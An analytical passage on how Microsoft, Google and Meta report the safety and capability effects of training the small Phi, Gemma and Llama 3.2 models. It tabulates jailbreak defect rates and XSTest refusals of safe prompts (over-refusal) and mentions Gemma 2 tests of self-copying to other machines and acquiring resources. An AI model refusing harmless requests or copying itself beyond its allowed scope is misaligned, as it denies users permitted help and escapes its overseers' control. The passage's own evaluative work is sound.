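To change this, the developers asked Phi-4 trivia questions several times each to estimate how often it got them right. They used GPT-4o to write a correct answer, a polite admission of ignorance, and an unanswerable variant of each question, such as one with a random name in place of a famous one. For fine-tuning, they paired each question with the correct answer if the base model usually got it right and with the admission if it usually didn't. They paired every unanswerable variant with the admission. In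 the DPO data, they ranked a correct answer above an admission of ignorance, and an admission above a wrong answer.

As post-training went on, the model declined more and more SimpleQA questions, and its score fell. The base model had scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which got 5.4, whereas the released Phi-4 got 3.0. Abdin and colleagues defend the result by pointing to the scoring rule. SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted questions. If *c* is the share of all questions that the model gets right and *a* is the share it attempts, this simplifies to

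$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

In their example, a model attempts every question and gets 6% right, for a score of 6%. After training, it declines 94% of the questions, gets 3% right and gets 3% wrong. Its score drops to 2 × 0.03 / 1.06, or about 5.7%, even though wrong answers have fallen from 94% of questions to 3%. This happens because eliminating wrong answers can at most double the score under this formula, so losing half of the correct answers is enough to cancel the gain.

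The defence is convincing on the main point, because few users would prefer the model that is wrong 94% of the time. But the training also reduced the number of correct answers. Under the formula, a score of 3.0 means that the released model got between 1.5% and 3% of the questions right. The base model, if it attempted nearly everything, must have got more than 5% right. Abdin and colleagues reply that some of the lost answers were lucky guesses. This is plausible, and their DPO data did reward the model for answering when it could, but they don't estimate how many were guesses. Even after the training, Phi-4 sometimes makes up a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name.

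The developers deliberately caused most of the drop in the SimpleQA score and regard it as an improvement, though subtracting one column of the stage table from another would count it as a loss of capability. The drop is also the clearest case in the Phi reports of Microsoft publishing a lower score and arguing that the change was justified. It would have been appropriate to report any losses from safety data in the same way.

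### Phi-4's safety scores

Microsoft ran Phi-4 through the internal harm tests it had used for Phi-3. The percentages are defect rates, so lower is better, but groundedness is scored so that higher is better.

| Test | Phi-3-medium | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (0 to 5) | 4.787 | 4.619 |
| Protected third-party content | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Continuing harmful text | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Summarising harmful text | 11.2% | 10.2% |
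| Jailbreak | 11.1% | 7.3% |

Phi-4 improved markedly on protected content and jailbreaks. On the test for continuing harmful text, it did worse than every other model in Microsoft's comparison, including both versions of Mistral 7B, which had rates of 2.6% and 1.8%. Abdin and colleagues report Phi-4's score without comment. The older models' scores match those in the Phi-3 safety paper, so Microsoft probably copied them instead of running the tests again. If the AI that plays the hostile user had changed between the two papers, that change would account for part of the difference in scores between Phi-3-medium and Phi-4.

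Microsoft's red team spent two weeks on Phi-4, compared with six on Phi-3. It found behaviour similar to Phi-3's, along with several risky behaviours that the developers addressed in further rounds of safety training. The team also found that character strings an algorithm had optimised to break Phi-3-medium's safeguards didn't work on Phi-4. But Microsoft did not report a figure comparable to the 75% reduction it gave for Phi-3, capability scores from before and after the extra safety rounds, or an XSTest result, so the stage table came with less information about over-refusal than Microsoft had given for Phi-3.

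### Phi-4-mini and its rivals

Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, followed in early 2025. A sister model, Phi-4-Multimodal, also accepts images and speech. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* calls the approach to text safety "almost identical" to that in *Phi-3 Technical Report*, so the break-fix cycle continued. The main change was that the developers used GPT-4o-mini to translate the safety data into the other languages Microsoft prioritises, and checked the translations.

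This report is especially useful because Microsoft ran the same safety tests on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. In each cell of the harm-test table below, the first figure is the share of harmful responses to GPT-4o's hostile prompts, and the second is the share when testers added known jailbreaks before the same prompts.

| Model | Violence | Sexual content | Self-harm | Hateful content | Average |
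|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 6% / 2% | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 2% | 3.75% / 1.25% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 7% / 4% | 6% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 2% | 4% / 2.25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7% / 11% | 7% / 8% | 0% / 1% | 2% / 10% | 4% / 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 1% / 1% | 3% / 6% | 4.25% / 5.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8% / 11% | 8% / 8% | 1% / 1% | 3% / 12% | 5% / 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7% / 20% | 6% / 14% | 1% / 3% | 3% / 19% | 4.25% / 14% |

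The six models score almost the same without jailbreaks, but with them Qwen's average more than triples, while those of the two Phi-4 models fall. Microsoft attributes the fall to the Phi-4 models detecting the jailbreak and becoming more cautious. This is good protection against jailbreaks already in circulation, but it is little evidence of protection against new ones, and the developers may well have trained on similar examples. Phi-4-Multimodal was, however, more likely to give undesirable answers when human red-teamers manipulated the context or used persuasion.

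The XSTest results show how often five of the models refused:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 93.5% | 20.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 92% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 92% | 25.6% |

Phi-4-mini refused 13 more of the 200 unsafe prompts than Phi-3.5-mini and one fewer of the 250 safe prompts, so Microsoft made its small model stricter on dangerous requests without increasing over-refusal on this test. Llama refused fewer safe prompts than Phi-4-mini (39 compared with 52) and almost as many unsafe ones (two fewer).

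Some of these differences may not be real. Phi-4-Multimodal is Phi-4-mini with its language weights frozen and modules added for images and speech, and Microsoft says this leaves its performance on pure text unchanged. The two should therefore give much the same answers to XSTest, yet the multimodal model refused 14 more safe prompts. Either the test is noisy or the two text models weren't identical when Microsoft tested them. If the test is noisy, the gap between Phi-4-mini and Llama could also be noise, since it is about as large.

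Microsoft also averaged 22 capability benchmarks for four of these models. Phi-4-mini scored highest at 64.9, followed by Phi-3.5-mini at 62.3, Qwen at 61.4 and Llama at 58.0. Phi-4-mini also had the lowest harm rates of the four. These results don't show whether safety training lowered its capability, because the table doesn't include a version of Phi-4-mini trained without safety data.

Across seven languages other than English, the average harm rate fell from 6.6% for Phi-3.5-mini to 3.9% for Phi-4-mini, while the English rate fell only from 4% to 3.75%. This is what one would expect if the translated safety data worked, though Chinese remained the weakest language, at 6.25%. The score on a multilingual version of MMLU also dropped, from 55.4 to 49.3. Microsoft attributes this drop to a larger share of code in the training data at the expense of other languages, rather than to multilingual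 safety training. The multilingual maths score rose from 47.9 to 63.9.

This report also has a table of scores by training stage, but it covers an experimental version of Phi-4-mini that Microsoft trained to reason at length. The model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose from 71.8 to 90.4 over three steps. The table has no safety scores, so it doesn't show whether the model still refused harmful requests after training on 60 billion tokens of reasoning data. Microsoft had earlier compared Phi-3.5-Vision with and without safety training, but it didn't repeat that comparison for Phi-4-Multimodal.

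### Phi-4-reasoning-vision: two numbers

In 2025 Microsoft released reasoning versions of Phi-4. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's red team had tested one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and that the evaluation included Toxigen, a benchmark of hateful language about social groups. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model, built on Phi-4-reasoning, that also accepts images.

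This model was trained in three stages. The first connected the image encoder to the language model, and the second, by far the largest, taught it to answer questions about single images. The third used 3.2 million examples and combined long documents, sets of several images and safety data. The safety data included four public datasets (Hateful Memes, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and WildGuard) and Microsoft's own examples of requests that the model should refuse. Aneja and colleagues don't say how much of the third stage was safety data, and they give no scores from before that stage. VLGuard was one of the tests for Phi-3.5-Vision and Phi-4-Multimodal, but it is less suitable as an independent test of this model because it was used in training.

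The safety results consist of two defect rates, 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. Aneja and colleagues say only that these come from an automated evaluation of "safety policies". They omit details that Microsoft had published for Phi-3: results for five scenarios, the severity at which an answer counted as a defect, the scores of competing models and refusal rates on XSTest. They mention tests of jailbreaks, copyrighted material and invented information but give no separate results for them. Without the prompts or the threshold, readers can't tell whether 1.4% is better or worse than Phi-4-mini's 3.75%, or whether the model achieves it by refusing too much.

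Lack of experimental effort can't be the reason, because the same report carefully studies whether one kind of training data harms another skill. The researchers trained a five-billion-parameter version of the model several times with different amounts of maths and computer-use data. When they raised the number of computer-use examples from 450,000 to 850,000 and kept everything else the same, the score for locating items on a screen rose from 48.2 to 60.0, while a visual maths score barely changed (37.4 and 37.3). Replacing the computer-use examples with safety examples would have made this a direct, if small-scale, measurement of the safety tax.

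As of early December 2026, this appears to be the newest Phi report, and Microsoft is moving its products to a different model. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out the plan to replace Phi Silica, the Phi model in Windows, with Aion Instruct. The new model has 2.3 billion parameters and open weights, and *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has already replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser.

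## Google's Gemma: from published safety scores to summary statements

Gemma is a family of open models that Google develops from the same research as its proprietary Gemini models. Google releases the base models as well as the instruction-tuned ones, which Microsoft declined to do for Phi. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, says the developers expect releasing both to help researchers study the effects of instruction tuning.

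Google's own safety figures became scarce after the second generation. In this table, "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Generation | Sizes | Published safety figures | Text benchmarks with both base and instruction-tuned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 2B, 7B | Human ratings with confidence intervals, ten public benchmarks | One (TruthfulQA, 7B only) |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Human ratings, nine public benchmarks, tests of dangerous capabilities | Two |
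| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | None on harmful answers | Thirteen, about four of them with matching settings |
| Gemma 3n (2025) | E2B, E4B | None | None |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B, 31B | None | None |

### Gemma 1: safety and instruction following rise together

Google asked human raters to compare answers from Gemma with answers from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. About 400 prompts tested basic safety, and about 1,000 tested how well the models followed instructions in creative writing, coding and other tasks. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means that the two models did equally well. *Gemma* gives results for the original models (version 1.0) and for an update (version 1.1), with 95% confidence intervals:

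| Model | Safety win rate | Instruction-following win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, version 1.0 | 58% (55.9 to 60.1) | 51.7% (49.6 to 53.8) |
| 7B, version 1.1 | 63.5% (60.7 to 66.1) | 61.2% (59.3 to 63) |
| 2B, version 1.0 | 56.5% (54.4 to 58.6) | 41.6% (39.5 to 43.7) |
| 2B, version 1.1 | 60.1% (57.3 to 62.8) | 45% (43.1 to 46.9) |

The 7B model's win rate rose 5.5 points on safety and 9.5 on instruction following, while the 2B model's rose 3.6 and 3.4. The intervals for the two versions of the 7B model don't overlap on either measure, but those for the 2B model overlap slightly on both.

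The confidence intervals for the safety win rates may be too narrow. With one rating for each of 400 prompts, they would extend about four points on either side of the win rate, but Google's extend only two or three. Google therefore probably collected several ratings per prompt. Ratings of the same prompt tend to agree, so treating them as independent would overstate the precision. With the wider intervals, the 7B model's gain in instruction following would still be clear, but the safety gains could be due to chance.

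Even if all four gains are real, they don't show that safety training didn't reduce capability. Google doesn't explain what changed between the versions, and both had safety training. The developers chose the data mixes and training settings to make the models more helpful while minimising harm, so the update could have changed both the chat data and the safety data. A gain from better chat data could outweigh a loss from extra safety data.

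The safety rating may also partly measure general quality. Mistral won 24.6% of the safety comparisons against the updated Gemma 7B. In Microsoft's XSTest results, a Mistral 7B model refused hardly any unsafe prompts, while Gemma 7B refused nearly all of them. The versions may differ, but raters who rewarded only refusals probably would not have preferred Mistral so often. If they also rewarded clear and useful answers, any general improvement would have raised both win rates.

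Google had better evidence about the trade-off between safety and capability than it published. To choose the fine-tuning data, the developers had a large language model compare answers from a test model and a baseline model on separate sets of prompts for instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. Like the candidates in Microsoft's break-fix cycle, these models differed in their training data and had separate results for safety and other qualities, but Google published none of those results.

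The public benchmarks contain a hint of a trade-off that the win rates don't show. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks about people from different groups. The text contains the answer to its unambiguous questions but not to its ambiguous ones, for which the model should say that it can't tell. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the 7B model's score fell from 92.54 to 86.06 on the ambiguous questions and rose from 71.99 to 85.08 on the unambiguous ones. A model that had become less inclined to say "can't tell" would produce this pattern. The update had a different effect on the 2B model, whose scores fell by 3.6 points on the ambiguous questions and 0.7 points on the unambiguous ones.

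### Gemma 2: more figures, with the main one missing

For the second generation, Google replaced Mistral with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o as the opponent in the safety comparison. It also stopped using an opponent for instruction following and instead reported the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives these results:

| Model | Safety win rate against GPT-4o | Prompts with every instruction followed |
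|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 42.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55% | 37.7% |

Gemma 1.1 7B had a safety win rate of 63.5% against Mistral but only 42.8% against GPT-4o, so a win rate means little without the name of the opponent. The new 2B model beat the older 7B model on both measures, although its lead in instruction following is within the margins of error. Google gives those margins for instruction following but no longer for safety. (The 9B model's wins, ties and losses on safety add up to only 95.7%, which suggests a misprint.)

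Results on the public safety benchmarks are more mixed. This table shows eight of the nine. Lower scores are better for RealToxicity and Toxigen, which measure how toxic the model's text is, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Benchmark | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | 7.03 | 8.04 | 8.16 | 8.25 | 8.84 |
| Toxigen | 29.64 | 38.75 | 48.32 | 39.30 | 38.42 |
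| BBQ, ambiguous | 58.97 | 86.06 | 83.20 | 88.58 | 85.99 |
| BBQ, answer in text | 53.9 | 85.08 | 69.31 | 82.67 | 86.94 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.24 | 45.34 | 43.72 | 50.27 | 51.60 |
| Winogender | 50.14 | 57.64 | 52.91 | 79.17 | 77.22 |
| Winobias, type 1 | 55.93 | 59.22 | 59.28 | 78.09 | 81.94 |
| Winobias, type 2 | 89.46 | 89.2 | 88.57 | 95.32 | 97.22 |

The 2B model became more toxic on both toxicity tests, and its Toxigen score rose from 29.64 to 48.32. The large improvements were on Winogender and Winobias, at 9B and 27B. These tests measure whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. A higher score can come from less bias or from better language comprehension, so the gains may partly reflect capability.

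A change in test settings could also explain some of the differences on BBQ. Google lists one worked example for the ambiguous questions in the first report and four in the second, but the Gemma 1.1 scores are identical in both. Either one description is wrong or Google compared old scores from one setting with new scores from another.

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model helps with a dangerous request or refuses a harmless one. Google did measure the first internally. It used software to help write many adversarial prompts, and human raters judged whether each answer broke Google's safety policies. Google writes that Gemma 2's violation rate was significantly lower, especially on child safety, but doesn't give the rate for any model.

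The Gemma 2 report gives many more figures for dangerous capabilities. The 27B model solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set of hacking exercises, 1 of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 from a harder source. In ten tasks that involved copying itself to other machines or acquiring resources, it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the full tasks. These tests measure what the model could do for someone with bad intentions, but they show little about whether safety training made it refuse or how much capability it lost as a result.

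### Six rising scores

*Gemma 2* also contains a small base-to-instruct comparison at all three sizes, on MMLU and on MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems:

| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, instruction-tuned | Change | MBPP, base | MBPP, instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 52.2 | 56.1 | +3.9 | 30.2 | 36.6 | +6.4 |
| 9B | 71.3 | 72.3 | +1.0 | 52.4 | 59.2 | +6.8 |
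| 27B | 75.2 | 76.2 | +1.0 | 62.6 | 67.4 | +4.8 |

All six scores rose, so post-training as a whole didn't reduce performance on these two tests, though the safety data alone may have lowered the scores.

The developers suggest that the instruction-tuned models are simply better at understanding formatted questions. This is plausible for MMLU. In another experiment, they scored models on it with 12 combinations of format and evaluation method, and the standard deviation was 2.1 points for the 2B model, 0.9 for the 9B and 1.0 for the 27B. The MMLU gains at the two larger sizes are therefore no bigger than the typical effect of a change in format. The MBPP gains are larger relative to the number of points available, but Google didn't publish a similar experiment for MBPP.

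Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about capability. In Khalil and Mourad's test of factual recall, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B scored 8 points lower than the base version, even though both of Google's scores for that model rose, including the one on a multiple-choice exam.

Some of Google's later figures for the same models disagree with these. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the instruction-tuned 9B model's MMLU score as 71.3, which would reduce its gain to zero. It also lists HumanEval scores of 20.1, 40.2 and 51.8 for the three instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, the same scores that the earlier report gives for the base models. Google probably copied the wrong row. Comparing the two sets would suggest that post-training had no effect on HumanEval scores.

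### Gemma 3: the streamlined evaluation

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, with post-training that differed from Gemma 2's in several ways. Google first trained the model on the outputs of a larger instruction-tuned model, then used reinforcement learning to improve its helpfulness, maths, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability while minimising harmfulness. Because Google trained for all of these goals together, the report describes no separate safety stage.

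The report dropped the human safety ratings, the public safety benchmarks, and the tests of hacking, self-copying and persuasion. The developers call the new evaluation "streamlined" and justify it by saying that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. They reserve in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that may pose a heightened risk.

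Two safety evaluations remained. In the first, human raters again judged answers to adversarial prompts, and the developers describe the violation rate as "significantly low" without stating it. The second used multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Google concludes that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas is low but doesn't give the scores. The report does give figures on another risk, that a model repeats passages from its training data. Google found that Gemma 3 did this much less than earlier models and found no personal information in the repeated passages.

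The rule of thumb makes sense for dangerous capabilities. If a stronger model can't carry out a cyberattack, a weaker one with similar training probably can't either. It makes much less sense for harmful answers and over-refusal, which depend on how each model responds to its own post-training. Microsoft gave Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium identical safety datasets, yet the smaller model refused more than twice as many safe prompts. A Gemini model's refusal rate would therefore be a poor predictor of Gemma's, and results for Gemma 3 27B wouldn't establish how the 1B model behaves.

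### Gemma 3's capability losses

The report has far more data for comparing base and instruction-tuned models than its predecessors, but most of the scores for the two kinds of model come from different test settings. The developers usually gave base models several worked examples in the prompt and instruction-tuned models none. On MMLU, they also scored the base model by which answer it rated most likely but had the instruction-tuned model write out its answer.

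The settings for the base and instruction-tuned models match on MBPP and HumanEval. They probably also match on RULER and MRCR, two tests of finding and using information in long texts, since Google reports both models' scores in one table and lists only one set of settings for each test. In the table below, "32K" and "128K" are text lengths of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each cell shows the base score followed by the instruction-tuned score.

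| Benchmark | 4B | 12B | 27B | Same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 46.0 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 73.0 | 65.6 → 74.4 | Yes |
| HumanEval | 36.0 → 71.3 | 45.7 → 85.4 | 48.8 → 87.8 | Yes |
| RULER, 32K | 67.1 → 61.4 | 90.6 → 80.3 | 85.9 → 91.1 | Probably |
| RULER, 128K | 51.7 → 46.8 | 80.7 → 57.1 | 72.9 → 66.0 | Probably |
| MRCR, 32K | 44.7 → 49.8 | 59.8 → 53.7 | 63.2 → 63.2 | Probably |
| MRCR, 128K | 40.6 → 44.6 | 56.9 → 49.8 | 60.0 → 59.3 | Probably |
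| GSM8K | 38.4 → 89.2 | 71.0 → 94.4 | 82.6 → 95.9 | No |
| MMLU | 59.6 → 58.1 | 74.5 → 71.9 | 78.6 → 76.9 | No |
| ECLeKTic (facts across languages) | 11.0 → 4.6 | 17.2 → 10.3 | 24.4 → 16.7 | No |

Coding scores on HumanEval rose by 35 to 40 points. Scores on the long-text benchmarks RULER and MRCR fell in eight of twelve comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was 23.6 points, for the 12B model on RULER at 128K.

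These are the clearest capability losses in any of the Gemma reports, and the developers don't comment on them. Elsewhere they write that the new post-training method "brings gains across all capabilities", though they may mean gains over Gemma 2. Safety data is probably not the main cause. Google trained the base models on sequences of 32,000 tokens and extended the length to 128,000 only at the end of pre-training. If most of the post-training examples were much shorter than that, the models could have lost some of their new ability to handle long sequences, whatever the examples were about. This wouldn't by itself explain why the 12B model lost so much more than the 27B.

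The drops of 1.5 to 2.6 points on MMLU are much harder to interpret. Gemma 2's MMLU scores rose after instruction tuning when both the base and instruction-tuned models received worked examples. Gemma 3's instruction-tuned models received none, so the difference in testing could have caused the whole drop. The same doubt applies to ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge on which the base models received two examples. But all three models lost 6 to 8 points on it, and Khalil and Mourad found a 29-point loss of factual recall in Gemma 3 27B, so a real loss is at least plausible.

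### Gemma 3n: separate testers, no published rates

Gemma 3n is a 2025 version for phones and other small devices. According to Google's model card, *gemma 3n E4B it*, several red teams tested the models, each with its own goals and measures. People outside the development team then ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. They gave the developers their main findings but withheld the test prompts, so the developers couldn't train the model to pass that test.

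This is a sound answer to the doubt about Microsoft's 75% reduction, where readers can't tell whether the test prompts influenced the training. If Google published a fall in its violation rate, it would be more convincing than Microsoft's figure, but in the card, Google reports only "minimal policy violations" and significant improvements over earlier Gemma models on severe ones. Google acknowledges that most test prompts were in English.

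Readers can't use the card to compare the base and instruction-tuned models either. It reports scores for the base models on 11 benchmarks and for the instruction-tuned models on an entirely different set, which includes MMLU and HumanEval.

### Gemma 4: low refusals, without a rate

Google released the first Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of Google's public documentation. The technical report followed in July. The two smallest models are E2B and E4B (the "E" stands for "effective"). E2B has 5.1 billion parameters, but more than half are in tables used only for lookups, so Google counts its effective size as 2.3 billion. E4B has 8 billion parameters and an effective size of 4.5 billion.

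Gemma 4 can reason at length before it answers, and it scores very well on capability benchmarks. Its E2B model scores 43.4 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with 42.4 for Gemma 3 27B, and E4B scores 58.6. But the benchmark tables in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cover only the instruction-tuned models, mostly with the reasoning mode on. Google also released the base models, so outsiders can test them, but the report includes no base model scores for comparison.

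The developers describe the safety results in a few sentences. They report major improvements in every content safety category compared with previous Gemma models, while keeping "unjustified refusals low". In tests without an external safety filter, models of all sizes produced minimal policy violations on text and images.

This is the first of the four main Gemma reports to mention refusals of harmless requests, so Google evidently checked for over-refusal. But "low" might mean 1% or 10%, and a low rate could still be higher than Gemma 3's. The comparison of violation rates is also vague. Google had already called Gemma 3's rate significantly low, so a major improvement might be a fall from 10% to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

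The categories have also changed. Google's list of prohibited content for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 included personal information that could lead to harm and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The Gemma 4 list includes neither, so an improvement in "every category" may not cover them.

Google's other documents don't include the missing numbers. The model card from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, repeats the safety statements almost word for word and gives benchmark results only for instruction-tuned models. The safety paragraph on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, covers the security of the company's infrastructure and gives no test results.

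### A claim of no loss, repeated four times

Google does make one claim that resembles a measurement of the alignment tax. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that including data to encourage relying on the supplied text, hedging, and refusing in order to avoid made-up answers improved performance on factuality tests "without degrading model performance on other metrics". The report names neither the factuality tests nor the other metrics, and it gives no scores to support the claim.

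If the developers tested this directly, they must have compared models trained with and without the data. This is the right kind of comparison, and even a short table of results would have been valuable. Nearly the same sentence appears in the reports on Gemma 1, 2 and 3, although Google changed its post-training methods considerably between them. Google may have repeated the experiment for each generation, but none of the reports describes one.

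The first two reports add that the finding follows earlier work on Gemini. *Gemini* (2023) does give figures for factuality. In the version of Gemini Pro that Google offered to software developers, post-training halved the rate of inaccurate answers and increased the accuracy of attribution to a supplied text by 50%. It also raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model correctly hedged from 0% to 70%. These results support the claim that such training improves factuality, but the table has no scores for maths, coding or other abilities, so it doesn't support the claim that the training leaves them unharmed.

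A factuality test that counts only wrong answers wouldn't detect a drop in correct ones. Phi-4 gave fewer correct answers after Microsoft trained it to admit ignorance. Because Google doesn't name its tests, readers can't tell whether the same happened to Gemma.

The claim covers refusals of questions that the model can't answer reliably, such as one about an obscure election. Training a model to refuse help with a bomb or a scam uses different examples and could have different side effects, so even full figures for the claim wouldn't show that safety training doesn't reduce capability. Google makes no comparable claim about training the model to refuse harmful requests, apart from the statement that unjustified refusals stayed low.

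### Google's stated reason

In its Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports, Google writes that it balances development speed with targeted safety testing while following its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced AI. This is a reasonable explanation for running fewer tests, since studies of persuasion with human participants take time, and a small open model weaker than others already available may not justify them.

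That defence doesn't explain why Google withholds results it already has. Human raters had labelled the answers for Gemma 3, and someone at Google had judged that Gemma 4's unjustified refusals were low. Violation rates on adversarial prompts are easy to misread and aren't comparable between companies, which would be a better defence. But Microsoft dealt with the first problem by printing a warning beside its chart, and the second doesn't prevent Google from comparing its own models. Google could run Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on the same prompts and publish each model's violation rate and rate of unjustified refusals. This would add four numbers to the report and take almost no development time.

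## Meta's Llama 3.2: a model card backed by a larger model's safety study

Meta released two small text models on 25 September 2024 as part of Llama 3.2, one with 1.23 billion parameters (1B) and one with 3.21 billion (3B). It documented both in one model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, and an announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). Neither document gives a safety score for either model. For the safety method, the card refers readers to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report Meta had published two months earlier on models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

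### Two benchmarks in both tables

The card lists scores for the base and instruction-tuned models in separate tables. Only two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, appear in both. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 32.2 | 49.3 | +17.1 | 5 for both |
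| MMLU | 3B | 58.0 | 63.4 | +5.4 | 5 for both |
| ARC-Challenge | 1B | 32.8 | 59.4 | +26.6 | 25 for base, none for instruction-tuned |
| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 69.1 | 78.6 | +9.5 | 25 for base, none for instruction-tuned |

All four scores rose, but the scoring method changed along with the model. The card labels the base scores "acc_char" and the instruction-tuned scores "acc". According to Meta's evaluation notes for the earlier Llama 3.1, "acc_char" is based on the answer letter that the model finds most probable, and "acc" on the letter that it writes. Google made the same switch on MMLU for Gemma 3.

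Guessing would score about 25 on either test, so the 1B base model did little better than chance. It may well have known more answers than that but failed to match them to the right letters, a skill that instruction tuning teaches. This would also explain why the gains are so much larger at 1B than at 3B.

Other published scores for the same base model support this reading. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares a later Meta model with Llama 3.2 1B and reports that the older base model scores 38.28 on ARC-Challenge, 5.5 points more than in Meta's own card, and 65.69 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The card gives the instruction-tuned version 41.2 on HellaSwag. A reader who combined the two documents would find that post-training lowered the 1B model's HellaSwag score by 24.5 points and raised its ARC-Challenge score by 21.1. The HellaSwag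 drop probably comes from the scoring. A base model does well on that test if it assigns a higher probability to the right ending of a passage than to the wrong ones, which is close to what it learned in pre-training, while the instruction-tuned model had to state its choice in a reply.

The card's long-text scores are also easy to misread. The 1B base model scores 96.8 on a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find a fact hidden in a long document, and the instruction-tuned model scores 75.0 on a test with nearly the same name. The second test is harder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a version in which testers hide four facts and ask the model for two.

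The way Meta built the small models also makes it harder to tell whether the safety data reduced capability. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the network in a single step. To recover the lost performance, it then used distillation, training the smaller network to imitate the predictions of the 8B and 70B models. Both steps came before the base scores, so they can't directly explain why the scores rose afterwards, but the pruned models may not have recovered fully by then. In post-training, Meta ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training) and DPO, and added synthetic data chosen to improve summarisation, reasoning and other skills. If this restored some of what pruning had removed, the gain could easily hide a loss from the safety data.

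None of the four differences is therefore usable as a safety tax, or even as a clean base-to-instruct comparison.

### A measured cost for compression

Meta does publish losses in the same card when the subject is quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. The card compares the ordinary 1B model with three compressed versions on the same tests, with the same settings:

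| Benchmark (1B, instruction-tuned) | Uncompressed | Simple compression | SpinQuant | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| IFEval | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| BFCL V2 (using software tools) | 25.7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 |

Meta released versions compressed with SpinQuant and QLoRA. It also tested a version with simple compression for comparison but did not release it. Readers can see that simple compression lowers the GSM8K score by 11.3 points and SpinQuant lowers it by 3.8. QLoRA does not lower it, but reduces the IFEval score by 3.9 points.

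Meta could have measured the safety tax in the same way, by training a 1B model without safety data. This would have taken more work than simple compression, because Meta would have had to repeat the post-training. According to the card, training the 1B model took 370,000 GPU hours. Making the QLoRA version, which involved two more rounds of supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, took about 1,300. Repeating all of the post-training would have taken more, because it involved several rounds, but probably still a small fraction of the 370,000.

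The card has no safety scores for the compressed versions either. On its documentation page *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta writes that they have "the same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. Meta bases this claim on its procedure, but a compression method that can take ten points off a tool-use score, as SpinQuant did, could also change how often a model refuses.

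### What the card reports about safety

Meta writes that it applied the same safety measures to Llama 3.2 as to Llama 3. The fine-tuning data combined human-written and synthetic examples, and Meta paid particular attention to refusals of harmless requests and the tone of refusals. Red teams with experts in cybersecurity, machine learning and several languages repeatedly attacked the models, and Meta used what they learned to improve its test sets and safety training data. This process is similar to Microsoft's break-fix cycle, but the card doesn't give the number of rounds or a figure comparable to Microsoft's 75% reduction.

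Meta ran its automated safety tests on systems in which separate filters screened the user's prompt and the model's answer. It did not publish the results, which would have measured the model and filters together.

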